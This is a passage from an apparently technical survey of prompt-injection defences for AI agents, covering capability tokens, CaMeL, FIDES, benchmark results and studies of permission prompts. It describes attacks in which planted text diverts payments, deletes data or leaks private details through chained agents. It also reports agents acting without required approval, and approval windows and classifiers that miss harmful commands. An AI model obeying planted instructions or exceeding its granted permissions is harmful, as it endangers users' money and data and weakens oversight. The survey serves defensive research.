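| AgentCap, InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% → about 5% | 73.6% → 59.6% |

On tasks without an attack, AgentCap lowered the completion rate by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, agents completed 78% of these tasks with AgentCap and 68% with Progent. Progent's model often wrote rules that allowed only the values it predicted, which blocked legitimate calls with other values.

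Progent did worse here than in its own paper, partly because the tests differed. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao restored two attacks that Shi and colleagues had excluded, in which planted text steers the agent towards a different hotel. They also had an interest in showing that their own system was better. Still, their comparison is more useful than one between figures from separate papers, because they tested both systems against the same attacks with the same model.

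The two 0% results also call for caution. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao fixed their policies before the tests, and the tests with GPT-4o exposed gaps in them. Some attacks used values that the policy did not protect, and others used fields that it had not marked as untrusted. The gaps remained when GPT-5.4 resisted every attack, so part of that result is due to the model. Zero successes in 949 independent attempts would suggest a true rate below about 0.3%, but these attempts were not fully independent because AgentDojo reuses the same attack goals across many tasks. Real attackers can also change their approach.

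In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn against relying on fixed sets of attacks to test defences. They cite research in which adaptive attackers, who design attacks with a particular defence in mind, defeated twelve defences, most of which had reportedly stopped almost all attacks. Those defences mostly tried to make a model recognise or resist malicious text, whereas Progent enforces its rules with an ordinary program. In Narisetty and colleagues' small test, Progent still blocked most attacks, and an attack designed to defeat it did no better than the standard ones. Shi and colleagues' own adaptive attacks succeeded only slightly more often. AgentCap has not yet been tested against adaptive attackers.

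These systems also do worse on more realistic work. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark whose tasks are more open-ended and include helpful instructions in the material the agent reads. Nearly all defences with near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks struggled on it. A system that refuses to act on anything the agent reads will also stop it from following a colleague's to-do list when the user wants it to.

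### Open permissions that no attack tried

An attack fails in a benchmark if the model ignores it, even if the authorisation system would have allowed it. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the authorisation systems directly. For each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, they generated tool calls that the task did not need and recorded which each system would allow.

In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a scheduled rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent allowed the correct payment but also payments of 0, 0.01 and 12,000. AC4A, which Sharma helped to build, did the same when one model wrote its policy, but refused even the correct amount when another model wrote it. A system called Permission Assistant allowed only the correct amount. A benchmark that recorded only whether the agent paid the rent and whether it ignored the attacker would not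 have shown these differences.

Sharma and colleagues measure the excess authority, which they call over-privilege leakage, as

L = Σ w(c) · a(c) ÷ Σ w(c)

The sums cover the unneeded calls. The value a(c) is 1 if the system allows call c and 0 otherwise, and the weight w(c) ranges from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment to someone else. If the unneeded calls are one such read and one such payment, leakage is 1/28, or about 4%, when the system allows only the read, and 27/28, or about 96%, when it allows only the payment.

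Two of the five systems in the study had leakage within 0.009 of each other, but one of them completed 37 percentage points more tasks. It was also slightly stricter, so better protection does not always mean less completed work. However, the measure depends on what its designers consider necessary. AgentDojo's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels, and the rest follow from Sharma and colleagues' rules, under which even a harmless look at the account balance counts as excess.

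### Mistakes in the policy

Mellafe Zuvic and Shi's group disagree about whether a model should write the policy. Mellafe Zuvic objects to any rules that a model has influenced, even if it wrote them in advance. Shi and colleagues argue in effect that nobody can write rules by hand for every request. Their model writes the first rules before it reads anything an attacker could have planted, and the solver prevents those rules from being expanded later without approval.

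This arrangement is a good defence against prompt injection, but it does not prevent honest mistakes such as the rent rule. Zhu and colleagues gave language models a plan and a list of permissions and asked for the smallest sufficient set. Leading commercial models matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. On average, the models' choices allowed 1.03 to 2.19 times as many operations as MiniScope's. The plans were artificial and MiniScope's own method defined the right answer, but the models' tendency to grant too much is still a concern because excess permissions rarely cause a visible failure.

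People also grant too many permissions. Zhu and colleagues found that six connectors linking ChatGPT or Claude to services such as Gmail and Notion requested more permissions than their stated functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete email, although its stated functions only involved reading it.

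Policies can also be too strict by mistake. Using their analysis program, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that one of their own customer-service policies, with only eight permissions, made it impossible to delete a customer's record, because one rule required another permission first and a different rule forbade holding the two together. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan built 600 artificial office tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needs. Repeatedly revising the tasks and the company policy reduced conflicts with the policy's limits from 46 to 3. Noyan has not yet tested the proposed authorisation system, but the conflicts give some idea of how much revision even an invented company's policy needs.

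A policy can also score perfectly because it was based on the labels used to grade it. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), a policy of this kind blocked every unauthorised action. The researchers then wrote a separate policy without access to the labels, and it also blocked every unauthorised action. This is better evidence, but as they acknowledge, the same group wrote both policies. An outside company's security staff might have chosen to allow different actions.

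*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. MiniScope's evaluation included some of these measures. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time, and in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A model generated those requests, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often real users would have to confirm them.

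### Harmful calls within the limits

A correct policy can still permit harmful actions. *NOMOS* (2026), which converts written policies into checks on tool calls, reports that no attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks succeeded by the benchmark's own measure. But planted instructions still diverted some payments to the wrong recipient. The user had paid these recipients before, so the policy allowed the payments, and AgentDojo did not count them as successful attacks. In nine office tests, the agent deleted things on an attacker's orders. In another case, it emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request.

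Shi and colleagues state that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the least privilege for the task. They excluded the two hotel attacks partly for this reason, since an agent that books travel must be able to book any suitable hotel. They also argued that a person given the same false information would make the same mistake. That is a fair reason to exclude the attacks from a test of authorisation, but a deceived agent would still book the wrong hotel for the customer.

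Narrower tokens could prevent some of these harms. A payment token could name one recipient instead of relying on a list of familiar ones, and each file deletion could require a separate token. The rent payment is harder to protect because the right amount appears only in the landlord's notice. If someone has forged the notice, even a token for exactly that amount will authorise the wrong payment. The user would need another source for the amount, such as the lease or a call to the landlord.

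### The broker as a target

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker has the most dramatic result of the four systems. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, and all 8,100 actions in the simulated company without it. But 1.5 is the average number of actions that the scenarios delegated to the sub-agent, and the researchers chose the size of the simulated company. The test confirms that the broker enforces its tokens correctly, but it doesn't show how far permissions could be narrowed for real work, because there was no live model and no task to complete. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

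The broker also concentrates authority. It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens, but an attacker who stole its secret key could sign a valid token for any action. The broker uses the same key to sign and check tokens, so any other program that checked them would need a copy. AgentCap's checking program needs only a public key, which cannot sign new tokens. But its policy engine still holds the signing key, and in the shop's case, whoever makes the refunds must also hold the payment key. MiniScope likewise stores the user's real logins for every connected service. A break-in at a company that ran such a system for many customers could resemble the Salesloft Drift theft.

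It is reasonable to accept this risk because something has to hold the payment key, and a small program that never treats a customer's email as instructions is a safer holder than an agent that does. The test version of the broker has about 160 lines of code, few enough for the complete analysis that Anderson required of a reference monitor. But VotalAI's commercial product adds an identity service, a policy database, content filters and a management website, and a flaw in any part that can change permissions could undo the protection. The shop can limit the damage by using a payment key that cannot change the payout account, if its provider offers one. An attacker who takes over the broker could then issue false refunds but not redirect the shop's earnings.

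## Experiments that keep untrusted data from directing actions

A system that checks each tool call separately can approve every step of a data theft. Suppose an assistant handles a shop's email, and a complaint contains a hidden request to include last week's order confirmations in the reply. The assistant needs permission to read and answer mail, so it can comply without breaking a rule and send other customers' names and addresses to a stranger. Researchers have responded with rules about which permissions an agent should not hold together, and with agents in which outside text cannot determine the next action.

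### Permissions that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three features of an agent that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. A tool that reads and sends email provides all three. GitHub's official connector for agents also did, because it could read public issues filed by strangers, read private code and publish proposed changes.

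When untrusted content could make an agent leak private data, companies usually fixed the flaw by blocking the route by which the data left. But people who connect tools from different makers create combinations that no maker has checked. Simon Willison advises them to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should do no more than two of these things:

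- process untrustworthy input
- have access to sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, Meta's rule requires supervision by a person or another reliable check. The rule covers more than Willison's trifecta, which is about stolen data. For example, it applies to a false refund, which leaks nothing but changes something in a sensitive system.

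| What the shop's assistant gives up | How it would work | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads messages from staff only | It cannot handle complaints |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It has no order records or payment access | It cannot look up or refund a payment |
| Acting without supervision | It drafts replies and refunds | An employee has to approve each one |

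None of these versions settles a complaint without help, and many useful agents have the same difficulty. Meta concedes that some popular uses, such as unwatched background processes, will not fit the rule. It does let an agent change its permissions partway through a session, so an agent could search the web first and then lose its outside connection before opening internal files.

The rule also counts an agent's abilities without considering how broad each one is. A session that reads one customer's complaint, holds only that customer's records and can reply only to that customer has all three abilities, but an instruction hidden in the complaint could extract little that the customer doesn't already know. An assistant with access to the whole mailbox has the same three abilities and is far more dangerous. Meta therefore describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

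Eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations proposed a more general trade-off in 2025. They would protect agents against prompt injection by constraining them "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*).

### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the mail

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets one agent have all three abilities but separates the parts that use them. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal, in which a planning model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan and records where every value came from.

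In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the email and never will.
2. The interpreter runs the first line, which fetches the email, and records the mailbox as its source.
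3. The next line gives the email to the quarantined model and asks for Bob's address. The answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address and records that it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a policy that the recipient must be trusted. If the user's policy already trusts this address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

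Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for forwarding mail, and the program contains no such step. The attacker can still make the model return a false address. Willison's 2023 design would have sent the reminder to that address, but CaMeL blocks this last step because its interpreter has recorded that the address came from the email and not from the user.

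DeepMind calls the interpreter's records capabilities. They are tags on data, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which carry the authority to use a resource.

CaMeL therefore has two protections. The fixed program keeps outside text from adding actions, a property called control-flow integrity, and the policies limit which values the program's actions may use. Some tests switch off the policies, and in that setup CaMeL would not block the false address.

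Provenance tracking is also more practical because CaMeL makes its plan before it reads the complaint. The interpreter therefore does not have to treat every later decision as if it came from the customer.

### FIDES labels the data

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, plans one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. If the agent makes z from x and y, then

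readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and z is trusted only if both x and y are. For example, if Ana, Ben and a supplier may read the price list, and only Ana and Ben may read a customer's letter, then a summary of both is for Ana and Ben.

Before a tool runs, an ordinary program checks the labels against the tool's policy. A payment might require that the decision to pay rests on trusted data only. A message might require that

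recipients ⊆ readers(contents)

The second rule would have stopped the theft of the order confirmations. Each confirmation is for the shop and the customer who placed the order, so the assistant could not have sent it to anyone else.

Labels alone would make the agent nearly useless, because after reading one customer's email the planner would be working from untrusted data and could not make any more payments. FIDES therefore replaces the email with a variable name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without seeing the email's contents, or query a quarantined model about them.

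A user might want the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner's next step depends on whether there is a request, so it queries the quarantined model, which may return only yes or no. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and participants, which go to the calendar without passing through the planner. A policy can reasonably accept the yes-or-no answer because a single bit of information is too little to contain an instruction, but the answer may still be false.

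The planner can also open a variable and read everything in it, but the policy then blocks the actions that require trusted data.

### PRUDENTIA plans around the policy

FIDES does not tell its planner which calls the policies will block, so the planner may open an email it did not need to read and then be unable to finish the job. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, which gives the planner the labels and policies in advance. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

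PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. For example, if an email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

This saves effort but concentrates the risk in one decision. If the user misses a hidden eleventh instruction, it will also count as trusted under the policy. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people catch harmful requests, so their experiments do not measure how often users would miss one.

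### Results from 2025 and early 2026

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text from the planner was not enough by itself.

Two choices made it easier to reach zero successful attacks. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses, but a real operator does not know in advance where attacks will appear. They also excluded three cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks on FIDES. Their reasons included that a policy had blocked the call, that the policy allowed the message, and that the attack had changed only some text. These reasons are fair in a test of the policies, but a user might still object to the altered text.

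The cost in ordinary work was high. These are the shares of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| AgentDojo tasks | Unprotected agent | Same agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups of tasks, FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same kind of policies, but 34 points lower than that of an ordinary agent without policies. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with a weaker model.

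Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to FIDES. An unprotected agent scores well only because the benchmark lets it act freely, whereas many real products ask the user before each consequential action. They therefore count how many tasks an agent can finish with at most k requests for approval:

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k requests ÷ all tasks

In their February 2026 results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, the ranking is reversed:

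| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals (TCR@0) | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent that asks only when a policy fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

The right comparison for FIDES and PRUDENTIA is the system the user would otherwise run. They save work for a company that already requires approval of every payment, but add restrictions for an OpenClaw owner whose agent runs commands without asking.

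On WASP, a set of attacks on agents that use websites, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and needed no approvals, while attackers diverted ordinary agents in 15–61% of cases. This result is less informative than it looks because the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent could do both without reading any untrusted text.

### The October 2026 tests of CaMeL

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models and with several agents working together. The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents, such as one for email and one for the calendar, and an orchestrator assigned the work. They ran 949 attacks against each model in each configuration. They switched off CaMeL's policies, so the results measure only the effect of the fixed plans.

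| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With the extended version, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Almost all of the average improvement comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two strongest models resisted nearly every attack without help, so the test could show little benefit for them. Better attacks may still succeed against them. *Bounded Agents* cites a competition with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 frontier models sometimes obeyed, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At the lowest rate, someone who sends the shop 200 such emails can expect one to work.

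The few attacks that got past CaMeL all relied on one agent passing untrusted data to another that treated it as instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a system that reads job applications from a database and sends a summary to a coworker. The orchestrator correctly treated an instruction planted in the database as data, but then included the planted text in the summary it passed to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so it took the text as a command and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

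Multi-CaMeL closes this gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels. Its interpreter rejects any instruction to another agent that depends on a tool's output. This keeps a sub-agent from trusting text that its parent did not trust, much as the subset rule for tokens keeps it from gaining permissions its parent did not have.

CaMeL still makes agents less useful, though the effect is smaller for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two models by less than one additional point. The tool descriptions also needed extra detail, because the planner has no access to a tool's results and needs their format in advance.

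### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who rewrites an email until it works is a harder test than AgentDojo's fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, June 2026) tested ten defences against this kind of attacker, using five models that included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. One filter had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks got through. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models.

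Ma and colleagues explain that CaMeL resists reworded attacks because it checks where a value came from, and rewording an attack does not change that. This argument holds only if the policies are correct.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left more to the outside text. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request left the action open, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups of more specific requests. The shop can therefore lower its risk without new software if employees write "refund order 1042" instead of "deal with this complaint".

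### First use in products

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. Anyone can file a report, so its text is untrusted, and the agent may not change files while relying on it. The repository's files are private, so the agent may not quote them in a public comment. Microsoft has also described prototypes for GitHub Copilot CLI, its coding agent, and for the Model Context Protocol.

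FIDES is still experimental in Agent Framework, and developers have to turn it on. Microsoft gives no figures from real use but openly describes its weak points. The most serious is that a tool without labels counts as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label the shop's mailbox loses the protection without warning. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Microsoft is considering a stricter default.

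Once untrusted text enters the planner's input, it also restricts everything the agent does for the rest of the run, unless the developer removes it. If a call then breaks a policy, the agent can ask for approval, but the request includes little information about how the restriction arose.

### Flaws outside the guarantee

CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA all assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. Labels on data would therefore not have stopped the Drift thieves, who never went through an agent. Nor would they stop someone with a stolen OpenClaw gateway token, who could give orders as the owner. Kolluri and colleagues also exclude malicious tool descriptions, so the guarantee would not cover a harmful skill from ClawHub if the runtime loaded its text as trusted instructions.

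The interpreter can have bugs too. Suppose CaMeL's program starts with "refund = yes" and changes the value to "no" if the email mentions that the customer has kept the lamp. If the email leaves this out, the value stays "yes", and the interpreter may still label it trusted because the planner wrote it, even though the customer's omission decided the outcome. Another group had found this kind of gap in CaMeL's interpreter, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits it. Their proof that outside text cannot redirect the agents assumes an interpreter that catches every such case.

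FIDES's guarantee covers private data that the agent copies into a message, but deliberately excludes what an observer can infer from the agent's actions. If the agent posts a public notice only when a private email reports a fault, anyone who knows this and sees the notice can infer that the email reported one. Costa and colleagues accepted this because blocking every such inference would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something private. Lampson made a similar concession about covert channels.

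### Wrong policies and false information

Someone also has to write the policies, and a system that works correctly will still enforce a bad policy. Willison worries that ordinary users will struggle to write them, and that people who have to approve too many requests will start approving everything. Michael and Roesner (2026) point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that CaMeL and FIDES set policies for a whole product. Their example is a rule that passport details may go only to recognised airlines. It would block a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and it would let the details go to an airline even if the user never wants them shared. PRUDENTIA lets users override policies case by case.

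A check can also fail because it runs before the private data has been read. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A system that checks only what the agent has already read finds nothing private and allows the call. It has to determine beforehand what the tool will read.

Even good policies allow misleading content in permitted places. An email can cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and FIDES will send that summary to the user's manager because the user asked for one. Outside text can also affect which of the planner's prepared branches the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found this a serious problem for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. A policy can specify who may receive an email, but a click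 could have almost any effect, which leaves a policy little to check.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes. In one FIDES test, the user wanted the password changed if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The policy allowed the change because the agent had used only trusted data.

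### When the next step depends on the text

The request "refund order 1042" gives the planner the action and the order number before it reads the complaint. "Deal with this morning's complaints" is much harder to plan for. A CaMeL planner would have to prepare a branch for every kind of complaint, and any order number it used would come from a customer's email. Under a strict policy, an employee would then have to confirm each refund, which removes much of the reason for having an assistant.

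Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as depending on the data in this way, including more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues saw under CaMeL came from committing to a plan too early. In some, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as if it had the requested data.

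Longer plans can help by anticipating events such as a cookie banner or a failed click. Plans from Foerster and colleagues' planner average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Their agents still kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA to let an agent recover after a policy blocks it. APPA can start a temporary copy of the agent, let the copy read the untrusted text, and accept only an answer from a fixed list. The main agent never reads the text, so it keeps its permissions. In July 2026 they reported that APPA completed 64–91% of tasks and that no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The fixed list limits the possible answers, but a dishonest customer could still get the copy to choose a false one.

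## Studies of how people grant and limit authority

Researchers or trusted programs set most of the limits in the experiments so far. Ordinary owners of agents have to set their own limits, either by choosing a setting once or by answering requests while the agent works. Studies of phone users give a rough idea of how carefully people do this, and there is now some evidence about agents too.

### Attention to Android's warnings

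*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined how people responded to Android's old permission screen, using an online survey of 308 users and laboratory interviews and observation of 25 more. Only 17% of each group paid attention to permissions during installation, and 42% of the laboratory group did not know that permissions existed.

Only 3% of the survey's respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Laboratory participants did somewhat better, with 24% showing a competent but imperfect understanding and 20% able to describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. On an app store, people who understand permissions can protect others by leaving a bad review. Reviews work less well for an agent, because its requests depend on the task and its owner may be the only person who ever sees them.

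The comparison has limits, because Android showed its list of permissions before the user had used the app, while an agent usually asks in the middle of a job the user already knows about. This can make each request easier to judge, but an agent may make dozens of requests in a day.

### How five commercial agents ask

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried out five commercial agents. They gave each agent access to a test account or folder if its settings allowed this, asked it to do a task under every available setting, and then tried to withdraw the access.

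| Agent | What the user could set | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | It created an email draft under "Needs approval" without asking |
| Claude Cowork, which works on the user's files | Approval for access to a folder or for deletions | A reopened session kept its old permissions, and the user could not withdraw them |
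| ChatGPT chat mode | Approval of each action that needs a permission | The user could not approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode, which controls a remote browser | Nothing | It used Gmail without the permission that chat mode required |
| Codex | Approval by the user, or an automatic reviewer that is off at first | The reviewer covered every tool in the session or none |

The clearest mismatch was in the Claude chatbot. The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the request to create the draft as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. This example was harmless because creating a draft doesn't send anything. But apart from blocking the tool, users had no setting that guaranteed they would be asked to approve every action.

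The problem with Claude Cowork was that users could not easily withdraw permission to delete files. The app's request for this permission gave the impression that it would end with the task. New tasks did start without it, but the old task stayed in the app's history and could still delete files when the user reopened it. The researchers found no way to remove the permission except through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

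The researchers ran these trials themselves, without outside participants, so the results show what the interfaces allow, not how people use them. The companies also keep their code private and change it often.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research systems that let users influence an agent's permissions. Twelve tried to reduce the work for the user, 11 expressed policies in a formal language, and 12 enforced them without relying on a model's judgment. No system did all three. Users who grant too much at first need a way to correct it, but only six systems clearly let them change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. The commercial agents were better at this, despite Cowork's flaw.

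### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts.

That number alone does not show that people were careless, because even an attentive user will approve nearly all of an agent's requests if nearly all are reasonable. To measure attention, researchers would have to include some harmful requests and count how many people refused. Still, someone who has approved the last fifty requests has little reason to expect a problem with the next one. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research on privacy fatigue, which found that people who face too many decisions ignore warnings or grant too much.

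Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

One explanation is that people stop checking each step in advance and watch for trouble instead. That can work well for code, because a developer can undo a bad edit, but it works poorly for refunds and email, where a person may interrupt only after the money or message has gone. The figures also compare different people. Those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, so experience may explain only part of the difference.

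Even a careful user can approve the wrong action if the request doesn't show all of it. Until an update in early August 2026, invisible characters could hide part of a command in Claude Code's approval window. OpenClaw users can now approve commands from an Apple Watch, which saves time but leaves little room to read a long command.

### Fewer prompts through sandboxes and classifiers

A sandbox can make many permission prompts unnecessary because it replaces a series of small decisions with one boundary. If a command can only change files in one project and has no network access, the user has less reason to check it first. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. Its engineers may not be typical users, and the figure does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

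Claude Code's auto mode instead reduces prompts by using an automatic classifier, a model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The agent keeps the same authority. Anthropic announced in *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. People who had chosen another default kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch, and defaults set by an organisation did not change.

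In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

Catching most of these actions is a clear improvement for someone who had been running the agent with no checks, but it may be a step back for someone who read every request carefully. Which group is larger matters a great deal, and the 93% approval rate is not enough to determine this because it does not measure how many bad requests were among the 7% that users refused.

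If the classifier misses a harmful action, the agent performs it with all the user's authority, whereas a sandbox would still limit the damage. It therefore makes sense to use the classifier for actions that have to leave the sandbox.

### Problems and advice from OpenClaw's users

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) is a study of what OpenClaw's users and developers wrote about its security. The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, dated January to July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 possible security reports, and the researchers read these and kept 162. They also kept 180 of 358 GitHub issues that had a security label.

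Two people coded each report, using a standard list of software weaknesses. They found 521 instances, since one report could describe several.

| Kind of weakness | Instances | Share | Example of a reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | An agent sent Discord and Instagram messages without its owner's permission |
| Exposure of private data | 96 | 18.4% | Badly configured gateways leaked keys and chats |
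| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | An email could carry instructions to the agent |
| Running untrusted code | 61 | 11.7% | An installed package collected cloud credentials |
| Handling of secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Logins sat in plain text files |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Outsiders could reach a service meant for local use |
| Use of resources | 18 | 3.5% | A loop ran up model charges for six hours while the owner slept |
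| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | The owner had no record of what the agent did |

The most common weakness in the advisories was also an access problem, authorisation bypass. The two kinds of evidence overlap, because some issues on GitHub concern flaws that also have advisories. But many of the Reddit posts describe an owner's configuration rather than a bug. For example, putting an unprotected gateway on the internet creates a serious weakness that patching the code will not remove.

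These counts are based on what people reported, and Akhond and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit each problem. People are also more likely to post about an agent that misbehaved than one that worked. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant. But the models rejected more than 20,000 posts, so the filter could still have missed about 300 relevant ones, almost twice as many as the study kept.

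The same Reddit discussions contained 543 pieces of practical advice:

- 27% recommended narrower access, such as a GitHub token that can only propose changes.
- 17% recommended isolation, for example in a container or virtual machine.
- 14% recommended monitoring.
- 12% recommended care with skills and plugins.
- Better handling of credentials, human approval and network restrictions made up 10% each.

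Advice to limit in advance what the agent can reach (narrower access, isolation, credentials and network restrictions) made up 64% of the total, over six times as much as advice to approve actions. People who discuss OpenClaw's security online seem to trust limits set in advance more than approval prompts. The study counted recommendations, and only a few commenters described their own practice, so it does not show how many owners follow the advice or whether it prevented any harm.

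### What OpenClaw 2.0 left switched off

OpenClaw released version 2.0 in August 2026. TechSpot reported that sandboxing was still off by default. OpenClaw's *Configuration* page confirmed this on September 8 and stated that the values shown were defaults, not examples. The summary of the October release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), mentions no change to the sandbox, though it is only one line long.

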